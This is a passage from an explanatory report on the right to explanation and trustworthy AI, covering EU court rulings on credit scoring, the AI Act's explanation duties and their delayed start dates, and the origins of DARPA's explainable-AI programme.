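On this reading, the regulation gave people only a limited "right to be informed". Wachter and colleagues did not oppose a right to explanation, and suggested ways for legislators to add one.

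Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles disputed this reading in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017). They rejected the sharp line between explaining a system and explaining a decision. Most trained models are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same output. Anyone with a full account of the points system in the table above and the applicant's details can therefore work out her score of 140 and see where she lost points. Selbst and Powles also argued that information is "meaningful" only if it means something to the person who receives it, and that the test should be whether it helps them use their other rights, such as the right to contest the decision.

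The argument from determinism is logically correct but does little to help an applicant. A complete account of a neural network is a list of millions of numbers that determine her score but that she could not understand. Selbst and Powles's point about purpose is more useful because it gives a court a way to decide how much information is enough. Wachter and colleagues made the stronger argument about the drafting history, and the negotiators are unlikely to have deleted the right to an explanation from Article 22 by accident.

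In *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale doubted that the right to an explanation deserved so much debate, because people harmed by a bad decision want it changed, and an explanation may not help with that. They also pointed out that Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. In many of the best-known scandals, a person made the final decision, as the judge did in sentencing Loomis and the school board did, at least formally, in Houston. If an official's signature were enough to avoid Article 22, nobody would have to explain the decisions of the most controversial systems.

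### When a score becomes a decision

SCHUFA relied on this loophole. A bank had refused a loan to a German woman, whom the court papers call OQ, after the agency gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but called the factors and their weights a trade secret. It added that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to intervene, so she went to court.

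The judges in Wiesbaden saw a gap in the law. If the bank alone made the decision, SCHUFA had no duty to explain the logic of the score. The bank might have that duty, but it could not explain a calculation it had never seen. The judges asked the Court of Justice of the EU, which gives binding interpretations of EU law, whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

The Court of Justice of the EU, in *Case C-634/21* (2023), set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. Nobody doubted that SCHUFA produced its scores automatically. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, identifies the contested step as treating the score itself as a decision. The court took that step because, according to the Wiesbaden judges, a bank that received an insufficient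 score refused the loan "in almost all cases". The court held that producing a score counts as a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

The ruling gave applicants someone they could ask for reasons. The court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that holds whether or not anyone complains, so scoring of this sort is unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applies. The court left the judges in Wiesbaden to decide whether German law provided a valid exception.

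Under this test, a score's legal status depends on what people do with it. If two banks bought identical scores, Article 22 might apply to the one whose staff always follow them but not to the one whose staff often lend to people with low scores. The Houston teachers' ratings, which hearing officers could hardly disregard, would probably have met the test if a similar case had arisen in Europe. The court did not say how strongly a decision must draw on a score for Article 22 to apply. Refusing low scorers in "almost all cases" is enough, but a lender that refuses two-thirds of them and reviews the others could argue that the score was only advice. To rebut this, an applicant would need figures on the lender's past decisions, which she is unlikely to have.

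### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The SCHUFA judgment settled who owed people meaningful information but not what that information had to contain. A case from Austria answered that second question. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer known as CK a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her insufficiently creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency appealed, citing trade secrecy, and in October 2019 a federal court ruled for CK. By then the agency had told her little more than that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

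The agency then gave her nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the judgment, decided that she had already received enough. CK sued again. The Vienna administrative court appointed an expert, who recommended that the agency disclose:

- the personal data behind each factor, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula for the score
- the value that she had received on each factor
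- the intervals within which different data received the same value
- a list of scores by the same calculation rule from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the other items

The Vienna court wanted such a check because the information that the agency had given CK, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the phone company had refused her on the grounds that it was poor. The court feared that controllers could give people false information if people had no way to test it.

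In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, and complexity does not excuse the controller from giving one. The person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), "how they have been used".

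The court reasoned much as Selbst and Powles had. People cannot effectively contest a decision or give their view of it unless they understand the reasons for it, so information that omits those reasons does not serve its purpose. The court used Recital 71 to support this reading but based the duty on Article 15, which is binding. This answers the objection that recitals are not binding, but it does not make Wachter and colleagues wrong about Article 22, which still does not contain the word "explanation". Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, still call the right "implicit", which fairly describes the text of the law, though not the case law.

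Article 22 of the GDPR limits the right to significant decisions that are solely automated. The SCHUFA judgment widened the meaning of "solely automated". Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate right for some decisions that people make with the help of high-risk AI systems.

#### Why a formula is not enough

Handing over a complex formula or algorithm does not satisfy Article 15, and neither does a detailed description of every step, because most people would not understand either and so the right would not serve its purpose. If a company had sent CK several hundred pages of code, it would have disclosed everything without explaining the score. The judgment therefore rejects, at least as an explanation, both what the agency had offered and much of what the expert had asked for. The expert's list was designed to let somebody verify the score, which requires different documents from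 those that would help a person understand it.

The court suggested that, for profiling such as credit scoring, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This simpler explanation is in substance a counterfactual one. It is short and needs no mathematics, and the person can compare it with the facts of their life. The court offered it as one acceptable form of explanation but did not require it.

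A controller that explains a decision with counterfactuals has a lot of choice over which ones to report. Suppose an applicant would have passed with £2,000 less debt, three more years at her address, or a different postcode. She can use the debt figure to decide what to do next, but she may want to take the postcode to a regulator. German law, for example, forbids scoring on address data alone. The lender will probably prefer to mention the debt. The judgment requires relevant information about the procedure actually applied, which should stop a lender from leaving out the postcode if it mattered a great deal, but it sets no rule for how many changes to report.

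CK also did not get the means to check the calculation herself. The court pointed out that Article 15 separately entitles people to see their data and check that it is correct, and that she could demand the credit profile the phone company had relied on. If that profile differed from what the agency had told her, the agency had to explain how it had reached the result. These rights would let her discover a wrong birth date or a second, undisclosed score, but it would be much harder for her to catch an explanation that misdescribed how the model weighed correct data.

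#### Trade secrets

Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data where access would reveal a business or trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

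This kind of confidential inspection would have helped in the Loomis and Houston cases, because an official can examine the secret information while the decision system stays in use. But the authority needs staff who can understand a scoring model, and a person with a €10 phone contract at stake has to persist long enough to get that far. CK's dispute had been through two Austrian courts and an enforcement office before it reached the EU Court of Justice in Luxembourg.

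Companies can keep inspectors away from their models by giving people explanations that seem satisfactory. Arthur Cox (2025), an Irish law firm, advises clients to prepare a simple explanation of the data and processes behind a decision, in the hope that they won't have to disclose technical information. This advice is sensible and will probably produce clearer letters to customers, but it also means that experts are least likely to check the explanations that seem satisfactory.

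### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. It would reword Article 22 from a right not to be subject to automated decisions into a list of conditions under which controllers may make them, and specify that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for lenders to justify full automation. The duty to explain would remain, because it comes from Article 15, and controllers would still have to let people contest decisions.

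A less conspicuous part of the package may matter more for explanations. The Commission proposed letting controllers refuse Article 15 requests, or charge for them, when people abuse the right for purposes other than protecting their data. CK wanted an explanation because a company had refused her a phone contract, and many others who ask will have similar practical motives. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026), an article on a study by the European Trade Union Institute, reports that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. The study concludes that the package would weaken the data protection rights of every worker in the EU.

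The changes are not law. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, must both agree to them, and the Council has resisted parts of the plan. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early Council text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that the Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. White's summary of that position, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, covers the definition of personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents. It does not mention Article 22, so it does not show whether the Council kept the early deletion.

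Parliament expects to agree its position in February 2027, and negotiations between the EU institutions can begin only after that. Until the institutions pass a law, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the Court of Justice has interpreted them. The United Kingdom, which kept the GDPR when it left the EU, has loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

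## How did trustworthy AI become a goal of regulation, and what part does explanation play?

The GDPR gave people rights over particular decisions but did not set out what makes an AI system good. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to work that out. Their answer was "trustworthy AI", a phrase that soon spread from voluntary guidelines to international principles, a US government framework and the EU's AI Act. Explanation was part of the idea from the beginning, but as one requirement among several, and the binding rules require less explanation than the experts recommended.

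### The expert group's guidelines

The High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* in December 2018. The group linked ethics to Europe's competitiveness, reasoning that people would use AI more if they trusted it. But people can trust AI that doesn't deserve it, and the European Commission put more weight on deserving trust when it backed the final version in April 2019. Its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2019)168* (2019) calls for technology that puts people at its centre and is "thus worthy of the public's trust".

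According to the official summary of the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, both technically and in its social setting. The guidelines cover ethics and robustness but not the law. They base the ethical part on four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability.

The first three have close counterparts in medical ethics. Explicability was an addition that Luciano Floridi, a member of the group, and colleagues had proposed in *AI4People* (2018). They meant it to combine two questions: how does the system work, and who is responsible for the way it works? From the four principles the group derived seven requirements:

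- human control and oversight of the system
- technical reliability, safety and security
- protection of privacy and careful handling of data
- transparency
- fairness, including equal treatment of different groups
- benefit to society and the environment
- accountability

Explanation is part of transparency, along with keeping records of how a system reached its results and telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. The group wrote that whenever a system significantly affects someone's life, it should be possible to demand a suitable explanation of how the system reaches decisions. The explanation should be timely and fit the expertise of whoever receives it, whether a layperson, a regulator or a researcher.

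In its paragraph on *Explicability*, the group calls the principle "crucial for building and maintaining users' trust in AI systems". A better reason it gives is that people cannot properly contest a decision without an explanation. But the group conceded that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. For black boxes, it suggested substitutes such as traceability, audits and open communication about what the system can do. How much explanation a system needs depends on how serious the consequences of a mistake would be. The group worried little about poor shopping recommendations and much more about systems that help decide whether to release a prisoner on parole.

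XAI appears by name later in the guidelines, in a list of technical methods for making systems trustworthy. The group wrote that for a system to be trustworthy "we must be able to understand why it behaved a certain way". It described XAI as a research field that tries to make this possible, and called neural networks an open challenge because the numbers inside them are hard to connect with their results. It added that a tiny change to an image can make a network mistake a school bus for an ostrich. The experts therefore wanted XAI to make systems reliable as well as to inform users. They did not recommend a particular method or say how to tell a good explanation from a bad one.

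That gap remained when the group turned the guidelines into a checklist. Organisations tested a draft between June and December 2019, and the European Commission dates the final Assessment List for Trustworthy AI to July 2020. Two of its questions are whether the organisation explains the system's decisions to users and whether it keeps surveying users to check that they understand those decisions. A bank could answer yes to both while giving customers clear but wrong explanations, because neither question concerns faithfulness.

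### From Europe to the OECD and NIST

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, adopted its own AI principles in May 2019. One of the five is "transparency and explainability". Under the 2019 text, organisations should help people affected by an AI system to understand the outcome, and let anyone adversely affected challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it.

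In May 2024 the OECD revised its principles, partly in response to generative AI. The new version adds data sources and processes to the information that organisations should provide, but they need to provide it only "where feasible and useful". People harmed by an output should still receive information that lets them challenge it. The "feasible and useful" condition is realistic, since nobody can fully explain some models, but it also allows a company with a sufficiently complicated model to argue that the main commitment does not apply to it.

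In the United States, the work fell to NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurements and technical standards and does not regulate companies. Its *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is more precise than the European guidelines about what an explanation has to do:

- Explanation: the system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
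- Meaningful: the people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
- Explanation accuracy: the explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output or how it works.
- Knowledge limits: the system operates only under the conditions its designers intended, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

A system can meet any of the first three and fail the others. For example, a lender might tell every refused applicant "your income was too low" when its model relied on postcodes. Applicants would understand that reason, but it would be inaccurate. NIST also distinguishes the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision, so an explanation can be accurate even if the decision it describes is wrong.

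Unlike the others, the last principle concerns when a system should decline to answer. NIST's example is a program for identifying birds that receives a picture of an apple. It should report that it found no bird, rather than name a species and explain the choice. Declining to answer may help a user more than a detailed explanation of a wrong answer. The principle also applies to the loan reviewer's problem of finding the files that the model is likely to get wrong.

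NIST acknowledged in the same document that many factors besides explainability affect whether an AI system is trustworthy. Its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 describes trustworthy systems as valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, privacy-enhanced, and fair, with harmful bias managed. NIST presents validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics. An organisation may have to trade some characteristics against others, for example by giving up some predictive accuracy for a model that people can interpret.

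The framework also distinguishes three terms that people often use interchangeably. People can see what happened in a system if it is transparent, and how it reached a decision if it is explainable. If it is interpretable, they can understand why it made that decision and what the output means for the user.

### What the AI Act requires

The Commission announced plans for AI legislation in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. One of its stated purposes is to promote the use of "human-centric and trustworthy AI", and its preamble repeats the expert group's seven requirements as non-binding principles. The strictest duties short of a ban apply to two kinds of high-risk system. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including credit scoring, recruitment, policing and access to public benefits, and Annex I covers AI in products that already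 need safety approval, such as medical devices.

Three articles deal with people's ability to understand what these systems produce.

| | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What the duty covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | Enough transparency to interpret the output and use it appropriately |
| Article 14 | Provider | The deployer's human overseers | A design that lets them interpret, override and stop the system |
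| Article 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

#### Article 13: interpreting an output

Suppose a bank buys a credit model that gives an applicant a score of 640. To interpret the score, the bank's staff might only need to know that about 4 per cent of people with that score default, and that the model is less reliable for the self-employed. Or they might need to know why this applicant got 640 and not 700. The Act does not define "interpret", and only the second, more demanding reading would require an explanation of individual outputs.

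Most of the information that providers must put in the instructions is of the less demanding kind, such as the intended purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups. In Lee and See's terms, this is mainly information about performance rather than process. Providers must also describe any technical capability to explain outputs, but only "where applicable". However, the preamble states that deployers should be able to understand how the system works, and a court could rely on this to adopt the stricter reading. For now, a provider can plausibly argue that good documentation of an unexplained model satisfies Article 13.

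#### Article 14: overseeing a system

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article gives interpretation tools as an example of what might help, but does not require any. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate" to the circumstances.

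Under the AI Act, overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This is a weak requirement, because a reviewer with 200 files to clear may know that she is accepting too many recommendations and still accept them. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the Act puts the duty mainly on providers, although working conditions at the deployer also cause the bias. They also question whether the law should regulate the bias itself instead of requiring awareness of it.

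Article 14 also does not specify how to measure whether oversight works. A reviewer who never overrides the model and one who overrides it at random may both have the required powers, but neither improves on the model's decisions. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center's *The right to explanation in the AI Act* (2025), a manual for businesses commissioned by Austria's social affairs ministry, interprets the article as requiring general supervision, not a detailed examination of every decision. That is probably correct, but general supervision will not catch the individual cases the model gets wrong.

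#### Article 86: explaining a decision to the person it affects

The Commission's original proposal gave no rights to people affected by AI systems. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) recounts that the version the European Parliament approved in March 2024 added some, including a right to an explanation. Under Article 86, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer if the deployer made a decision based on output from a system listed in Annex III, the decision had legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

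The right can apply even when a human made the decision, unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation. It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. It does not cover critical infrastructure, and because it is limited to systems listed in Annex III, it generally does not cover AI in medical devices. A patient whose doctor followed a faulty scan-reading program would usually have to rely on other law.

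Article 86 leaves open how much the AI system's output must have influenced the decision. The Research Institute – Digital Human Rights Center thinks it must have been relevant and more than subordinate, while the Act's preamble refers to decisions based "mainly" on the output. The judge who sentenced Loomis said that a risk score had only confirmed his own view, and a judge who said the same under the Act could argue that he owed no explanation under either test. The institute also expects that a credit agency would count as a deployer of its own scoring system, so an applicant could ask the agency as well as the bank for an explanation. It presumes that only unfavourable effects count, which would exclude someone whose loan the bank approved.

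The content of the explanation is just as uncertain. A bank that writes "we refused your application because your score was below 600" has described the role of the system and arguably the main element of the decision, but the applicant still does not know what to dispute. The preamble states that the explanation should give people a basis for exercising their rights, so a court would probably want more than the cut-off. But Article 86 expressly mentions only the system's role and the elements of the decision, not the logic inside the model. A bank that bought its model can pass on only what the provider has made available, so a weak reading of Article 13 would also weaken Article 86.

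Some providers can avoid these duties by deciding that their system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. They cannot do this if the system profiles people, as credit scoring does. According to *AI Act* (Kowalski, 2026), the Commission's draft guidelines state that human involvement does not affect whether a system belongs in Annex III. This prevents companies from using an approach they had tried under the GDPR, where a person's formal approval could take a decision outside the rules.

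### When the duties apply

Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed many of the duties for high-risk AI. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The regulation also removes machinery from the Act's main framework, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by 2 August 2028.

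The reasons given in the regulation's preamble are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The standards matter for explanation because companies need them to turn a phrase like "sufficiently transparent" into requirements that engineers can test. As for the authorities, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a few countries had notified the Commission of their official contact points by summer 2026.

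The same regulation relaxed another duty that explanations depend on. Organisations must now support the development of AI literacy among their staff, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient. Deployers of high-risk systems will still have to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, but that duty also applies only from the new dates.

#### Does Article 86 already apply?

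The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which classify systems and set the duties of providers and deployers. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, part of the Commission's online edition of the amended text, places that article among the remedies in Chapter IX. Article 86 therefore applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But it gives rights only against deployers of "high-risk" systems, and the article that defines those systems does not apply to Annex III until December 2027.

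The right arguably exists now. Annex III already lists credit scoring, and the legislators did not include Article 86 among the sections they chose to delay. They delayed those sections because technical standards were missing, and such standards have little to do with a letter explaining why a bank refused a loan. However, Annex III lists the systems "referred to in" the postponed article on classification. Until that article applies, it is hard to say that any system on the list is legally high-risk, or to decide whether a provider's exemption is valid.

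A separate transitional rule considerably strengthens the second reading. The amended Article 111 covers high-risk systems that are on the market or in service before the relevant duties begin. The Act applies to their "operators", a term that includes deployers, only if the systems' designs change significantly from that date on. Every Annex III system in use today entered service before December 2027, so on a literal reading nobody can yet use Article 86 against the bank or employer running it. A bank that installs a scoring model in November 2027 and never significantly redesigns it might never owe anyone an explanation under the article. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

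A court might read the transitional rule more narrowly. The European Union explains in the regulation's preamble that the grace period lets companies keep selling an unchanged product without new requirements or certification, and answering a customer's question does not require changing the product. But the operative text refers to the whole Act, so the court would have to justify departing from that wording.

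Regulators and lawyers have mostly described the dates in general terms. The Austrian manual gave August 2026 as the start of Article 86, the right to an explanation, but it dates from before the postponement. A law firm's guide, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), treats 2 August 2026 as the starting date for everything that legislators did not postpone, which would include Article 86. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* likewise warns companies not to assume that all deadlines have moved. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, takes a broader view of the delay and gives 2 December 2027 as the date for the rules on Annex III systems. FEDIL, the Luxembourg business federation, leaves Article 86 out of its list of obligations in force since August 2026. A refused applicant would be unwise to rely on Article 86 before a court has interpreted it,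 and has a firmer claim under the GDPR if the decision was solely automated.

### South Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026, and its full title includes creating a foundation for trust. Like the EU, South Korea singles out sensitive uses, such as hiring and loan screening, which it calls "high-impact" AI. Operators of these systems must prepare and carry out a plan for explaining the final results, the main criteria behind them and an outline of the training data. They must also arrange for human oversight.

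The Korean law limits explanation to what is technically possible, much as the OECD's revised principles do. Article 86 of the EU Act has no such exception. This could make a major difference to a lender that cannot explain its model. In South Korea, the lender could argue that current methods cannot explain the model, although it might have to prove this. In the EU, it would still have to describe the system's role and the main elements of its own decision, which it should be able to do even when the model is opaque.

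The Korean law also sets out the basic principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation as far as is technically and reasonably possible. Such a principle may guide officials without giving a refused borrower an enforceable right. The penalties are mild, with a maximum administrative fine of 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines. In the EU, providers and deployers that violate their duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 86 is not among the duties that carry this fine, so the penalty for refusing an explanation will mostly depend on national law.

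US federal policy has moved away from regulating for trustworthiness. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy" AI in its title, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A White House budget office memorandum from April 2025 still requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before using it, keep it under human oversight and give people a way to appeal. These requirements apply to the government's own AI, not to private lenders or employers. Their duties come from other laws, such as the credit statutes of the 1970s.

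The administration remains interested in understanding AI, but for a different reason. According to its AI Action Plan of July 2025, people poorly understand how the most advanced models work internally, which makes the models hard to use in defence and other settings where lives are at stake. The plan recommends a research programme on interpretability, led by DARPA. In December 2025 Trump also ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. Explanation is thus a research goal for the federal government, but there is no general federal duty to explain AI decisions to the people they affect.

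### Does an explanation make a system trustworthy?

A system is not necessarily trustworthy just because people can explain it. Suppose a lender publishes a scorecard that takes 40 points from anyone living in certain neighbourhoods, and those neighbourhoods are mostly home to immigrants. Every applicant can follow the calculation exactly, but the scorecard is still unfair and might also be inaccurate. NIST's framework likewise warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, private, secure or fair.

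The expert group made a different claim, that understanding is necessary for trustworthiness, but its own concession about black boxes undermines it. If audits and traceability can replace an explanation when nobody can explain an output, then a system can be trustworthy without an explanation of that output, just as people trust aspirin because of its record.

The case for explanation is much stronger when someone wants to contest a decision. An applicant who believes the model misjudged her needs to know which facts counted against her, and she cannot learn that from good average results or an audit of 10,000 other applications. With the published scorecard, too, the explanation lets her see the deduction for her neighbourhood and complain about it.

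An explanation is most useful as evidence. It can reveal unfairness or a badly chosen input, but someone then has to recognise the problem and have the authority to fix it. Explanations give little information about security, privacy or environmental impact, which are also among the group's seven requirements.

### Is "trustworthy AI" a useful goal?

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the expert group, attacked its work on the day the guidelines came out. In *Ethics washing made in Europe* (2019), an article in the German newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*, he called trustworthy AI a "marketing narrative" invented by industry. He argued that only people, not machines, can be trustworthy. He also complained that the group contained only four ethicists and many representatives of industry. His task had been to help draft "red lines", uses that Europe should never allow, such as autonomous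 weapons and the state scoring of citizens, but other members had these softened into "critical concerns". He used the term "ethics washing" to mean that companies encourage ethical debate to delay effective laws.

Others had objected to the framing before the guidelines were final. The German campaign group AlgorithmWatch and Swiss researchers titled their comment on the draft *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*.

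In its guidelines, the group answered the point about machines by explaining that trust should extend to all the people and processes behind a system, not only to the technology. Floridi defended the guidelines in *Establishing the rules for building trustworthy AI* (2019) as a clear benchmark for judging whether developers were acting responsibly. Even Metzinger admitted that the guidelines were the best in the world on the subject.

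Later events count against the charge of ethics washing, at least in its simplest form. If the guidelines were meant to prevent regulation, they failed, because five years later the EU had a binding law, the AI Act. The Act bans social scoring and gives legal force to several of the group's requirements, but it does not cover military AI, including autonomous weapons.

The postponement strengthens the critics' argument. *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint position by the digital rights network EDRi, Amnesty International and other organisations, accuses the EU of promoting itself as a pioneer of trustworthy AI while weakening safeguards before they apply. It points out that the delay rewards providers for getting systems onto the market before the deadline. Providers that exempt a system from the high-risk category must still register it, but their public entry no longer has to include the reasons.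 EDRi blames industry lobbying for much of this. The official explanation that standards were missing is also credible, since companies would have had to follow rules whose technical details were unfinished. However, the burden of the delay falls on people affected by AI systems, who had no control over why the standards were late.

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt make a more theoretical criticism in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* (2024). They argue that the EU equates trustworthiness with acceptable risk. Legislators ban AI whose risks they find unacceptable, set conditions for high-risk systems, and present whatever passes as trustworthy. After reviewing research on trust in public institutions and AI, Laux and his colleagues conclude that this view of trust is too simple and that the EU is overselling what its law can achieve.

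A reasonable defence of the EU's approach is that a law making AI systems safer and fairer is valuable even if surveys of public trust never change. Regulators approve medicines by deciding whether the risks are acceptable, and most patients take them without asking for more. Officials can likewise check an AI system's error rate or instructions, but they cannot make people trust it by law. This defence supports the Act's safety rules, but it does not show that the Act will produce the promised trust.

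It also leaves open who decides which risks are acceptable. For most uses in Annex III, providers check their own systems against the Act's requirements, and the people being scored have no part in the assessment. Article 86 would at least let them question the decision made about them, but it may never apply to scoring systems installed before December 2027.

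## Why did DARPA fund explainable AI, and what did it ask for?

DARPA, the US defence research agency, wanted explanations for the analysts and drone operators who would have to act on a system's output, whereas the GDPR gives them to people affected by automated decisions. According to XAITK, the website that collects the results of DARPA's explainable AI programme, the planning dates to 2015 and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. Computers had once explained their output fairly well, and the programme was partly an attempt to recover that ability.

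### Programs that could show their reasoning

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections by applying if-then rules from medical experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) gives an example: if an organism is round and gram-negative (the result of a standard staining test), there is strong evidence that it is *Neisseria*. Because all the rules used the same small vocabulary, the program could translate any of them into English. It also recorded which rules it had tried and whether they had succeeded.

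A doctor could consult this record during a session. In one sample dialogue, MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, and the doctor types WHY. The program lists what it has already established, such as that the organism is gram-negative and rod-shaped. It then prints the rule it is trying to apply, which says that an infection caught outside the hospital would suggest a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again shows the larger goal, which is to identify the organism. The doctor can also type HOW to trace a conclusion back to the rule behind it or to her own answer to an earlier question.

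These explanations were faithful, since MYCIN displayed the rules it had used. But the rule about hospitals does not include the medical facts that make it true, so a doctor who doubted the rule would learn only that the program contained it. Stanford researchers who reused the explanations for teaching were surprised by how little a student could learn from them.

Doctors still wanted explanations. Teach and Shortliffe (1981), in *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, asked 146 physicians to rate 15 demands on a computer consultant from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42, and never making a wrong diagnosis at −0.45. The low rating does not mean they were indifferent to accuracy. Human consultants make mistakes too, and a doctor who expects an adviser to be wrong sometimes needs a way to check the advice.

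The sample did not represent the profession, because 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing and the other 61 had links to Stanford. The survey also measured what doctors wanted, which may differ from what improves their decisions. Teach and Shortliffe recommended explanations that were "understandable and persuasive", but a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis could do a lot of harm.

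### The analyst and the test operator

Unlike MYCIN, learned models do not leave a readable trace. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), the call for proposals that opened the programme, describes the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Rule-based systems could explain themselves, but they were expensive to build and handled real-world complexity poorly. Models that learn from data work better but are more opaque.

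The call describes two people who would depend on AI systems without being able to get explanations from them. An intelligence analyst receives recommendations from an algorithm that searches huge amounts of data. She has to discard false alarms, notice when the model has become outdated, and judge whether each item supports her hypothesis. A test operator tries out a new autonomous system and decides how to use it on future missions, often in conditions its designers did not plan for.

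David Gunning, who managed the programme, briefed potential applicants the next day. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) lists six questions that a user would want to ask. Two are why the system took a particular action and why it did not do something else. The others are when the system succeeds, when it fails, how to correct an error, and "When can I trust you?" As with the loan scores, a user could answer some of these from a record of past results, but an analyst could not learn from it why the system had raised the alarm in front of her.

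DARPA's reasons were practical and military. Its programme had two users in mind, the analyst and the operator, and its design gave no role to people affected by the algorithm's decisions, such as a person it picks out for investigation. Nextgov's *DARPA Wants Artificial Intelligence To Explain Itself* (2016) reported a further concern, that people would not make full use of AI until they trusted it not to fail. The programme's managers also recalled in 2021 that the press of 2015 was full of speculation about superintelligence and an AI apocalypse, and that everyone wanted to know how to understand and manage these systems. That mood may have helped the programme get attention, but the call bases its case on the analyst and the operator.

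### Three ways to build an explainable system

DARPA asked each development team for a model that could be explained and an interface that would explain it to a user. The call suggests three strategies for the model:

- Deep explanation means changing a neural network or its training so that it learns features people can name, or training a second network to explain the first one's output in words. Gunning (2017), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, an update on the programme, shows a system that identifies a downy woodpecker and mentions the red spot on its crown.
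- Interpretable models have a readable structure from the start, such as a short list of if-then rules or a diagram of causes and effects.
- Model induction treats a finished model as a black box. A second procedure tries out inputs, observes the outputs, and builds a simpler model that behaves in roughly the same way. DARPA's example was LIME.

Only an interpretable model is its own explanation. If a second network writes captions to explain an image classifier's decisions, it might mention a woodpecker's red crown because human descriptions of woodpeckers usually do, even if the classifier recognised the bird by the tree trunk behind it. DARPA even suggested that model induction could use story generation to "rationalize" plausible explanations of a system's reasoning.

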